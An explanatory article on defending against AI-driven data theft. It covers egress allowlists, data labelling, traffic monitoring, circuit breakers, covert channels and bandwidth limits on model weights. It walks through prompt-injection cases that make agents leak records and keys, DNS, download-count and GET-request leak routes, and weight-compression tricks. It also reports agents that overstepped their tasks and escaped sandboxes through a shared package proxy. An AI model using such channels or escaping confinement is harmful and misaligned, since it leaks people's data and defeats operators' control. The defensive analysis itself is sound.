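# Egress controls, data classification, traffic monitoring and automatic shutdown against AI-driven data theft

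## How data leaves an AI system, and the four controls against it

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data from a network, a system or a single device, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition used in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023). A support worker may e-mail a customer the customer's own invoice, but sending that invoice to a stranger is exfiltration, even though the two messages look nearly the same on the network. Exfiltration can also be unintentional, and NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, includes measures to prevent both intentional and unintentional cases.

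Many AI systems now act as well as answer, which gives data new ways out. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or e-mail. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design proposal that reports no measurements, describes how the model receives a goal, picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and continues until it judges the goal met. Each result is added to the text the model works from and can change what the agent does next. Because the agent picks its tools and arguments while it runs, nobody can read its program beforehand and list the places it will send data.

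Operators have four controls against data theft, all older than AI agents. They can limit where outbound traffic goes, classify data before it leaves, compare traffic with a normal pattern, and cut off suspicious sessions automatically.

### Three cases

An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The material may be a support ticket, a web page or, in the examples in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a code repository or a proposed change to one. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has one. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes the worst case, in which a successful injection lets the attacker choose every tool call and every argument, and concludes that any control worth relying on must sit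 outside the model.

An agent can also cross a boundary while pursuing its own task, without any attacker involved. For example, an operator might ask an agent to find out why a customer's file will not open. If its own tools fail, the agent might upload the file to a public repair site, and it may even complete the task that way. In 2026, agents at AI laboratories reached outside systems while working on their own tasks. Podala Narasimha describes a related category, "benign failure", for harm from model error, hallucination or a feedback loop. But an agent may overstep without any such error if it understands the task and takes a route that nobody authorised. A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions would not detect this, because the text contains no such instructions.

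In the remaining case, a person who has already got in, perhaps with a stolen password, uses AI to steal data faster. A model can read through file listings, write the scripts that copy data, and pick out what is valuable. It may run on the intruder's own computers, so the victim need not have an AI system. For the defender, the main change is having less time to respond. If work that used to take the intruder a week takes an hour, the people watching the network have only an hour to notice it.

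These cases have different causes, which call for different remedies, but each ends in an outbound transfer. The four controls act on that transfer or on the session that produced it.

### A support agent and a model cluster

The example used throughout is a company's customer-support agent, which reads tickets from strangers. The agent can query 100,000 customer records of 1 kB each, or 100 MB in total. It holds a 32-byte access key, a string that a program presents to prove that it is allowed to use a service. It also has a web tool for looking up things like delivery status. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what code can read, change and reach.

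The same company stores 1 TB of model weights on a separate cluster of machines. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

The weights are 10,000 times as large as the customer database, which is about three million times as large as the key. In hexadecimal, the key is 64 characters long, short enough to fit in a single web address. A control that counts bytes is therefore most likely to catch theft of the weights and least likely to catch theft of the key.

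The support agent also reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside. Serious harm typically requires all three properties together, an observation Podala Narasimha credits to the programmer Simon Willison. Removing any one of them limits what an injection can do. Podala Narasimha and NVIDIA also advise operators to keep secrets such as the key away from the agent, because it cannot leak a secret it has never seen. In Podala Narasimha's design, the separate programs that run the tools hold the secrets instead. The agent here does hold the key, because the example needs one very small item worth stealing.

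### The path of one outbound request

A ticket arrives with a hidden instruction: fetch a page at collector.example and append the customer's record to the address. Suppose the agent obeys.

The model writes a tool call containing the web tool's name and its arguments, here the address with the record attached. A separate program carries out the call, so it can be checked before anything is sent. Podala Narasimha places a gateway between the model and that program, which checks the agent's identity, the tool and the arguments against written rules and lets the call through only if they permit it. The arguments matter more than the tool's name, since the same web tool can look up a parcel or send out a customer record.

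Classification can act at this point, before anything has left. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing content for sensitive data, such as strings shaped like card numbers or exact copies of customer records, and blocks or reports it. Information-flow control relies on data labels instead, which state how sensitive a piece of data is and who may receive it. It carries the labels along as data is copied or combined, and checks them before anything is sent. In NIST's example, an item labelled Secret may flow to a destination labelled Secret, but an item labelled Top Secret may not. In the support company, the record is labelled "support staff only" and collector.example counts as public, so the check refuses the call. If the agent first condenses ten records into a summary, the summary has to inherit their label, or the check will let it through. Flow control restricts where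 the record may go even though the agent is allowed to read it.

Checks on tool calls are not enough if the agent is allowed to run code. Its script can open a network connection by itself, and NVIDIA points out that the program that checks tool calls cannot monitor what the script does. The later checks are therefore in the operating system and the network, where they also apply to the script.

The next step is the DNS lookup, which turns a name such as collector.example into a network address. Before connecting, the sandbox asks a DNS server, called a resolver, for the address, although in some networks a proxy does this for it. The lookup itself can carry data, because a resolver that does not know the answer passes the question on, eventually to a server that the owner of collector.example controls. If an agent looks up a name that begins with the access key, that server receives the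 key even if no connection follows. NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes query only designated, trusted resolvers, but this prevents the leak only if the resolvers also refuse names that are not on an approved list. Podala Narasimha's sample policy restricts connections and directs all lookups to one internal server, but it accepts every name, so data can still leave through lookups.

Once the sandbox has the address, it sends the request. Egress is network traffic that leaves a system or network, and an egress proxy is an intermediary that all outbound requests must pass through and that can refuse them. The proxy checks each request against an allowlist, the list of destinations that traffic may reach. Under default-deny, it refuses everything else. The company's allowlist contains the courier's tracking site and the service that hosts the language model, but not collector.example, so the proxy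 refuses the request.

If the hidden instruction had named a listed host, the proxy would have needed to inspect the contents of the traffic. DLP can run on the proxy too, but most web traffic is encrypted. A proxy that only relays an encrypted connection can see the host's name, the time and the number of bytes, but not the record. To read the contents, it has to decrypt the traffic and re-encrypt it before sending it on. NIST leaves it to each organisation to balance the confidentiality of encrypted traffic against the need to monitor it.

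Monitoring uses the proxy's log to compare activity with a baseline, which is a statistical description of what is normal for a user, agent or machine. (NIST's glossary uses "baseline" differently, for a predefined set of safeguards.) If the support agent usually sends the courier's site 2 kB per ticket, 5 MB to the same site in one night stands out. NIST's list of anomalies includes large file transfers, connections that stay open for a long time, and unusual protocols. Because the proxy checks one request at a time, monitoring is needed to detect a pattern spread over hundreds of requests that each looked acceptable. Monitoring will also flag some harmless sessions, and the share of harmless sessions it flags is called the false-positive rate.

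A circuit breaker automatically cuts a session, credential or connection when a set condition is met, such as an alarm from the monitoring or a run of refusals at the proxy. Podala Narasimha's version opens after repeated refusals or repeated failed repairs, regardless of traffic volume, and hands the matter to a human. A separate kill switch revokes the agent's identity, cuts its network access and invalidates its open sessions. Ending the support agent's session stops a database copy that is still running, but an access key that has already left the system stays usable until someone revokes it. NIST asks organisations to choose the least disruptive action that ends the suspicious event, which can include asking a human to respond.

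Once a request passes every check and reaches its destination, the company can no longer enforce anything, though the destination may itself expose the data. One way this happens is through a transitive path, a route to the outside through a permitted service with wider access. For example, if the allowlist includes a translation service that fetches any web page a user names, the agent can reach collector.example by having the service fetch a page from it. The model's host must also be a permitted destination, because the agent cannot work without it. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk, since any sensitive data the agent reads also goes to the model's provider.

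Data can also leave through a covert channel, which passes information through something not intended to carry it. An agent that may fetch only two harmless pages can leak the 256-bit access key in 256 requests by fetching one page for each 0 and the other for each 1. Anyone who can see which page it requests each time can read the key, even though every request goes to an approved host and contains no sensitive text.

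### What each control sees and needs

In NIST's catalogue, egress controls come under boundary protection (SC-7), data classification under information-flow enforcement (AC-4), comparison with a baseline under system monitoring (SI-4), and automatic shutdown under session termination (AC-12).

| Control | Question | What it can see | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress controls | Where is it going? | The host of each request; the contents only after decryption | Classification, to tell a harmless request to a listed host from one that carries records; monitoring, to notice misuse of a listed host |
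| Data classification | What is it? | Content or labels, at the points where a check sits | Egress controls that force all traffic past those points |
| Traffic monitoring | How unusual is it? | Volume, timing and destinations over many requests | Egress controls that keep normal traffic narrow enough to describe; a breaker that acts on its alarms |
| Automatic shutdown | Should it stop? | The refusals, matches and alarms that the other controls produce | Signals that are accurate and early; egress controls that hold data back until it acts |

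The needs in the last column affect whether each control works in practice. If a script in the sandbox can reach the internet without going through the proxy, the proxy's DLP filter never receives the customer records and can't block them. If the support agent may browse the whole web, its normal traffic is so varied that an upload to an unfamiliar site barely stands out. If it may reach only two hosts, a single attempt to reach a third is a clear signal, and the breaker can act on it without statistical analysis.

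## What destination limits can guarantee

An allowlist determines which machines the sandbox may contact directly. What those machines do afterwards depends on other settings and often on other people's software. Even for direct connections, the strength of the rule depends on which part of the traffic the filter can read.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter works on network addresses. Every packet carries the address and port number of its destination, and under default-deny a firewall drops any packet whose destination is not on its list. The check takes little compute and covers every program in the sandbox, including scripts that the agent wrote itself. But the operator wants to allow specific services, and an address identifies only a machine. Outside services change their addresses, which is why Podala Narasimha considers address rules insufficient for them. Unrelated websites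 also share addresses, because many companies use content delivery networks, which serve copies of their sites from shared machines. If the courier's tracking page is on such a network, allowing its address can also allow access to many other sites.

A DNS name filter monitors lookups and temporarily allows traffic to the address that the resolver returns for the courier's site. The operator no longer has to keep up with address changes, but other sites that share the address remain reachable. Podala Narasimha compares name filtering at the three large cloud providers on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Google's version accepts at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft sells its version as an add-on and warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Amazon's own network rules cannot filter by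 name, so operators there have to install something else. A name filter also needs a resolver that refuses unlisted names, and some deployed products left DNS open.

An egress proxy that reads only the host name removes the need for DNS lookups inside the sandbox. When a program requests a connection to the courier's site, the proxy checks the name, looks up the address and relays encrypted bytes in both directions. Because the proxy cannot decrypt the traffic, it cannot check that the request inside is for the same host. On a content delivery network, a program can name one host outside the encryption and request a page from another host inside it, a trick called domain fronting. Some networks refuse these mismatched requests.

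A decrypting proxy can check if the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox. It can also apply rules to the method (GET asks for a page, POST submits data) and to the path (the part of a web address after the host name). For the courier, the rule might allow GET requests for "/track/" followed by a 12-digit parcel number and refuse everything else. Twelve digits can still hold almost 40 bits, so seven invented parcel numbers could carry the 256-bit access key to anyone who can read the courier's logs.

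Decryption also has the most drawbacks. Programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working, and somebody has to write and maintain rules for each site. The proxy handles every password and record in readable form, so a break-in there exposes them all. It may also be the least tested part of the system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy the company had built itself.

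### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A decrypting proxy also lets the operator keep the access key out of the sandbox. Willison (2026) describes how the software company Deno does this in its hosted sandboxes. The operator registers the key together with the hosts that may receive it. Programs inside the sandbox see only a placeholder, a meaningless string. When a program sends a request to a registered host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. If a hidden instruction makes the agent send the string to collector.example and the destination filter fails to block it, the thief gets only the placeholder.

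The agent can still use the key during its session, because the proxy attaches the key to any request for the right host. If that host has a diagnostic page that repeats requests back, the key may even return to the sandbox in readable form. The method therefore protects against theft of the key, but the key's permissions have to limit what the agent can do with it.

In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for suspicious instructions had little to detect. Anthropic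 concluded that only limits in the environment would work, namely egress controls that block the transfer and file restrictions that keep the agent from reading the credentials.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this situation long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a service program somebody else wrote. The customer has to give it data but wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that if the program gives a wrong answer, the customer at least has evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

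Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. Others use channels that have to exist. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill for the service, and the program can encode information in the amount.

In the file-lock leak, the confined program never writes any data. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The confined program holds a file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. The confined program uses a second file to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses a third to signal that it has read the bit. The two programs can repeat these steps to send a message of any length.

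In Lampson's last example, the confined program needs no files to leak data. It alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine detects the changes in speed. Other activity adds noise, but a suitable encoding from information theory can get the message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero. The same reasoning applies to any shared resource that one side can affect and the other can measure. A sandbox therefore has at least a potential channel to anyone with whom it shares a processor, a disk, a cache or an outside service.

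Lampson grouped the leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the effect on machine speed. In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson had already suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the speed of covert channels. This helps much less when the secret is very small, because even at one bit a second the access key would leak in just over four minutes.

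He also gave a rule that is sufficient for confinement, total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He called it "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak. His replacement, the transitivity rule, lets the confined program call other programs but requires that any the customer does not trust be confined as well.

### The allowlist as a graph

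Each entry on an allowlist permits a call in Lampson's sense, so the operator has to ask what the called service can do next. This can be modeled as a graph with a node for every sandbox, service and outside host. An arrow runs from one node to another if someone who controls the requests to the first can make it pass information to the second. The allowlist, A, is the set of nodes one arrow away from the sandbox. The agent can reach every node in A and every node that can be reached from A by following arrows. Computing this full set, R(A), amounts to taking the transitive closure of the graph.

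If the filter works and the graph includes every arrow, data from the sandbox cannot get outside R(A). The allowlist guarantees nothing stronger, and the operator's proxy enforces only the first set of arrows.

Suppose the support company lets its agent write short scripts that need software libraries. To avoid giving the agent direct access to the public package registry, the company adds an internal package mirror to the allowlist. The mirror stores copies of packages and fetches missing ones from the registry. A now contains the courier's site, the model's host and the mirror. The firewall lets the mirror contact any host on the internet, though in ordinary use it contacts only the registry. If a flaw lets a caller choose which address the mirror fetches, the agent can have it fetch a collector.example address that contains the 64-character key. The sandbox's egress proxy records one permitted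 request to an internal server. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, since the caller uses the server's network access.

The size of R(A) therefore depends on a firewall setting for a different machine:

| What the mirror may contact | What the agent can reach through it | How the key could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Any host | The whole internet | One request to collector.example |
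| The public registry only | The registry and anyone who can read what it publishes | Public download counts |
| Nothing; staff load the packages | Other users of the mirror | Another sandbox with wider access |

Download counts work as a covert channel because PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, publishes them. A thief could upload 256 small packages in advance, one for each bit of the key. The agent then downloads only the packages that stand for a 1. Automated scanners also download new packages and make the counts noisy, but the thief can repeat the message until it is clear.

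The last row matters when a company runs several agents. One agent may have access to customer records but not the web, while another has access to the web but not the records. If both can read from and write to the same mirror, the first can leave data there for the second. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents used a shared package proxy as a message board to divide up work, though not to steal customer data. An operator who draws a separate graph for each sandbox would miss this kind of route.

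OpenAI's agents also used that package proxy to reach the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the same conclusion about reachability. People who write an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry. GitLab adds that each entry is a running service with its own flaws and network access, so an agent that takes over the service gains that access.

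GitLab recommends limiting the mirror's outbound connections to the registries it serves and blocking routes that a program downloading packages never needs, such as those for administration, configuration and renewing access tokens. Any internal service that an untrusted program can reach should get the same protection as one exposed to the internet. GitLab also recommends alerts for unusual use of the mirror, including a run of requests for packages that do not exist.

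Some arrows depend on which language model a service uses. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test web application whose model could call tools, and tried to manipulate the model into making requests that the attacker chose. Across five attack scenarios and seven models, susceptibility varied substantially, although the vulnerability was in the application around the model. If the support agent's allowlist includes such an application, it is safer to draw the arrow, because reading the application's code will not show whether the arrow exists, and a change of model could create one.

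### Destinations that accept uploads from anyone

Data can also leave through a permitted service that has no flaw or onward connection, if the service accepts data from accounts that the operator does not control.

An outside party reported such a case to Anthropic involving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because the product depends on it. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the host name was on the allowlist.

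Each account on the service was a separate destination behind the same host name. The graph would need a node for each account, and a filter that reads only host names cannot distinguish between those nodes. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it permits every function the host offers. The company fixed this with a decrypting proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, and it rejects options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. It has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

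Similar risks apply to file-storage services and code-hosting sites where anyone can open an account. Some providers offer limits on their own side, such as Google's VPC Service Controls, which Podala Narasimha notes can restrict where data flows even when a request carries valid credentials. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, similarly distinguishes between sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation, which determines what it may do there.

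### "Read-only" access to the web

Operators sometimes try to prevent uploads by letting an agent read any web page but submit nothing. This usually means the proxy allows GET requests and blocks POST. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson counts the assumption that this prevents uploads among the serious mistakes in OpenAI's sandboxing.

But a GET request can carry data in its address, like the customer record in the request to collector.example. It can also change things on the server. Under web standards, servers should not change anything important in response to a GET request, but a site's owner can ignore this rule. An old site may have a link that posts a comment, saves a page or creates an account as soon as someone opens it. Calling GET access "read-only" therefore assumes that every reachable server follows the rule, and the sandbox's operator has no control over those servers. Moody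 (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used an old German-language wiki as a message board.

Lampson's masking rule, a stricter solution for narrow tasks, requires the customer to determine everything that the confined program puts into a permitted channel. He compared it to a purchase order, where the customer can work out the bill in advance and the program cannot encode anything in it. At the support company, ordinary software could take the parcel number from the order database, make exactly one lookup for each ticket and hand the result to the agent, which would then have no influence over what the courier receives. An agent that does open-ended research cannot follow this rule, because choosing which pages to read is part of its job. The traffic to the model's host is also hard to mask.

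### What current guidance asks for

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents: blocking network access except to known-good locations, blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The two file controls also protect the network control. Settings for common download tools can contain web addresses, and an agent that changes those addresses can redirect later traffic. Some configuration files also contain commands that run outside the sandbox, where its network limits may not apply. NVIDIA recommends but does not require using a separate virtual machine and keeping secrets away from the agent.

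NVIDIA suggests asking the user to approve new destinations, alongside company-wide blocks that the user cannot override. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt how well such prompts work. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show how often users made mistakes, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as prompts accumulated. NVIDIA warns of the same problem.

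Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture of October 2026 leaves fewer decisions to the user. The agent can contact only an internal DNS server, the gateway that checks its tool calls, and one model endpoint. Sandboxes for generated code typically get no outside access. When a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person must approve it. Default-deny rules also apply to the tool servers behind the gateway, which limits the second hop as Lampson's rule requires.

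Strict isolation can also make monitoring harder. When corporate customers asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine confining the agent also kept that software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that these do not replace live monitoring.

### Whether isolation is enough

Security specialists disagree about how far isolation can contain capable agents, partly because they disagree about whether agents can break out. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which set OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine. The company concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for a model this skilled, because even a harmless feature like a display adds code to attack. Anthropic's report that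 its isolation software had been dependable is consistent with this, because it describes products in ordinary use, whereas Trail of Bits gave a specialised model the task of escaping. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens argues for stronger sandboxes, and his group has published a paper on software and hardware that would make escapes harder.

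The best reply from defenders of strict isolation is that the sandboxes that failed in 2026 were not strict. OpenAI's sandbox had a route to a package proxy that could reach the whole internet, so anyone who traced the connections could have found the way out beforehand. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open model from 2025 could have escaped as well, though he offers no test of this. He thinks the event surprised people only because they expected OpenAI to have sounder sandboxes. The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. He supports a scale that scores each barrier from 0 to 4. A proxy that programs use only because a setting tells them to scores 1, since a program can ignore the setting. An irreversible limit enforced by the operating system's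 kernel scores 3. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues more generally that a sandbox should replace trust in the agent with trust in a specification that people can test.

GitLab takes a middle position, accepting that existing controls still work but asking operators to draw up their lists with far more care. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* also says that known methods would have prevented the attack that followed OpenAI's escape, but it does not consider controlling increasingly capable agents a solved problem.

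These replies are convincing about that escape, but less so against the cryptographer Green's argument about agents that have to communicate. He starts from the agents that left each other instructions in a shared package cache, instructions that changed what the recipients did. He argues that if the agents used e-mail, Slack or shared documents instead, the ingredients of a worm would be in place. One agent could read a malicious message, follow it and pass it on to the next. None would have to break out of a sandbox, because every message would travel along a route that the agents' operators had approved.

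Stricter isolation does not remove those routes for an agent that must communicate with outsiders. A test of an agent's hacking skills can run with no outside contact, so the case for strict isolation is strong there, provided the isolation software has no exploitable flaw. But a support agent has to answer customers. If a stranger uses a ticket to trick it into including another customer's record in the reply, the message still goes to the address the company intended.

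## What volume limits can guarantee

When a destination has to stay open, the operator can still limit how much data leaves. Suppose that all outbound traffic passes through a device that forwards at most R bits per second, and that the thief cannot reconfigure it. An asset of S bits then takes at least

T = S / R

seconds to leave. The bound holds whatever software the thief has broken into and however well the thief disguises the data. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 Gbit/s the support company's model weights take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

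| Permitted rate | 1 TB of weights | 100 MB customer table | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds | 0.26 microseconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 80 seconds | 26 microseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 minutes | 0.26 milliseconds |

Of the three assets, volume limits usefully protect only the weights. To delay theft of the key by 93 days, the company would have to limit outbound traffic to one bit every 8.7 hours, which is too little to run any service.

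A volume limit protects the customer table less well than it protects model weights, because each customer record is worth something by itself. A limit of 100 bits a second would also stretch the theft of the whole table to 93 days, and it would still let the support agent send about 1,000 replies of 1 kB each per day. But about 1,000 customer records could leave on the first day. A model with a large part of its weights missing is of little use, so a thief gains almost nothing until most of the file is out, and the defender has the whole of T to react.

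### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic applied this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3. Its policy requires this set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. They included more than 100 security controls, some of which were what Anthropic called "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. These restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the model's weights. Most of the other controls followed established practice, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the bandwidth controls as more experimental.

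The controls limit the rate at which data can leave, which slows a theft, and they alert security systems to unusual bandwidth use so that those systems can block the traffic. Only the limit provides the guarantee in the formula, and Anthropic did not claim to have a strict limit yet. It expected to lower the rates over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. The immediate benefit it reported was better detection and response, because setting limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and how. It also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case the weights eventually need them.

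By February 2026, Anthropic no longer described its bandwidth controls as "preliminary." Its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them first among its notable protections for weights, and Anthropic says they make "multi-terabyte" weights slower to steal and the theft easier to detect. The list gives no rate, so an outsider can't calculate T. It also includes a rule that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which closes one route a thief might use to copy them to a place with looser limits.

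Anthropic's protections at this level are not meant to stop nation-states with novel attacks or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. These attackers are also the best placed to find an exit that the limiter does not cover. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists weight protection among the subjects of its later Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025). A commentary on a more recent report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's after-the-fact monitoring, a related safeguard, still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. A limit gives people time to notice a theft, so these gaps reduce its value.

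### Large outputs and compressed weights

The main objection to volume limits is that a popular model has to send its customers a great deal of data, and the limit cannot be lower than what they need. Even Greenblatt, an early advocate of the proposal, was unsure about it. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that it could cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees.

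In the forum post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimated that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB. To carry that much text, the limit must average at least 93 Mbit/s, so the two lower rates in the table above are too low. A thief who used the entire allowance could take the weights in about a day.

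The true theft time could be shorter. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). He assumed 2 bytes per token, counted half the tokens as output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much. But he calculated a trillion tokens as 500 GB, when at 2 bytes each they come to 2 TB. With this error corrected, his assumptions give 4 TB of output a day and a theft time of six hours. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights, which gives a theft time between 2.4 hours and 10 days.

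Volume limits also protect small assets poorly, because the time a theft takes depends on the asset's size relative to the legitimate traffic. Rinberg considered a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. If the adapter is 100 MB and its users need 1 GB of output a day, the theft takes 2.4 hours.

Greenblatt's remedy was to compress the answers before they reach the limiter and expand them on the other side, which allows a lower limit. Language models are good at compressing text because they assign a probability to every possible next token, so a coder can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The receiver runs the same model to decode the text exactly. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how far this and two more drastic methods shrink a model's output in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The times below are Rinberg's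 rounded estimates for 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of daily output.

| Treatment of the output | Size relative to the original | Tested on | Least time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 1 day |
| Coding with a general model | 0.18 | Real chatbot conversations | 5 days |
| Coding with an adapter for the topic | 0.09 | Real chatbot conversations | 10 days |
| Short rewrite, then coding | About 0.03 | Mathematics and programming problems | 20 days |
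| Ten yes/no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | Mathematics, science and programming problems | 250 days, if it always worked |

In the yes/no method, a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer, asks the large model inside ten yes/no questions about it and revises the draft. A copy of the small model can run inside the protected area and generate the same questions, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave. Among problems that the small model got wrong and a larger model solved, the method corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

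Those results overstate the method's benefit. The small model did almost as well on many of the easier tests when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% this way, compared with 23% with the large model's help. The large model also had access to the correct answer when it replied, which a working service would not have. Rinberg does not consider the method ready for use. Exact coding is closer to practical, but the sender and receiver must compute the same probabilities, and tiny numerical differences between their machines can ruin the decoding.

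Thieves can compress too. Weights are harder to shrink than text if the copy has to be exact, but a thief may accept a slightly damaged model. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika report up to 16-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, enough to cut a theft from months to days. They designed the compression for theft, where very slow unpacking is tolerable because it has to happen only once. At 16-fold compression, the ten days that the defender gained by coding the output with topic adapters shrink to 15 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) later took the same approach further. The S in the formula should therefore be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which the defender can only estimate.

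### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A thief who filled the whole allowance would crowd out all the customers' answers. One reader of Rinberg's post questioned whether every request to OpenAI could fail for 24 hours without anyone noticing. The reader argued that the amount a thief can take unnoticed depends on how much spare capacity the limit leaves for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can go on.

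Rinberg agreed, and defended the limit as a backstop that works even if nobody notices anything. He also valued its simplicity. A limiter should need fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that can't carry more than the limit, so engineers can easily check that it works. For busy periods, he suggested an allowance that refills at a steady rate and can build up to a fixed maximum. If the maximum is B bits, the bound becomes T = (S − B) / R. With 100 GB saved up, stealing the support company's weights at 10 Mbit/s would take 8.3 days instead of 9.3. If the company let the cluster save up a full terabyte, the limit would no longer guarantee any delay.

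Rinberg distinguishes three speeds of theft. Fast theft is over before people can intervene. In his example, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For 1 TB of weights, that is 100 MB per server, the size of the support company's customer table. Even at 1 Mbit/s per server, copying the whole model out takes only 13 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic of all machines that hold the weights, because a separate limit on each server multiplies R by the number of servers.

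Intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for people to investigate and respond. Slow theft takes months or years, and by the end newer models may have made the stolen one worthless. In Rinberg's view, volume limits should turn fast theft into intermediate theft, then monitoring and response should turn intermediate theft into slow theft. This strategy assumes a model loses its value quickly. A thief who wants it for its dangerous abilities might still find it useful after two years.

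A patient thief can also stay far below the limit. Hiding the data in 1% of the permitted traffic takes 100 times as long as using all of it, but does not disrupt customers or cause a spike in volume. A limiter only counts bits, so it cannot distinguish the stolen data from ordinary answers.

### Recomputing the answers

Checking the text itself can reduce how much a thief steals by sending data out slowly. An early proposal was to filter text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is to a language model. Weights written out as text look like gibberish and score high. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, pointed out that the filter could leave some traffic unchecked, because stealing 2 TB of weights through 1 GB of unfiltered traffic a day would take 2,000 days. But the filter can miss data hidden in fluent text, where a thief encodes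 it by choosing between wordings that are all natural.

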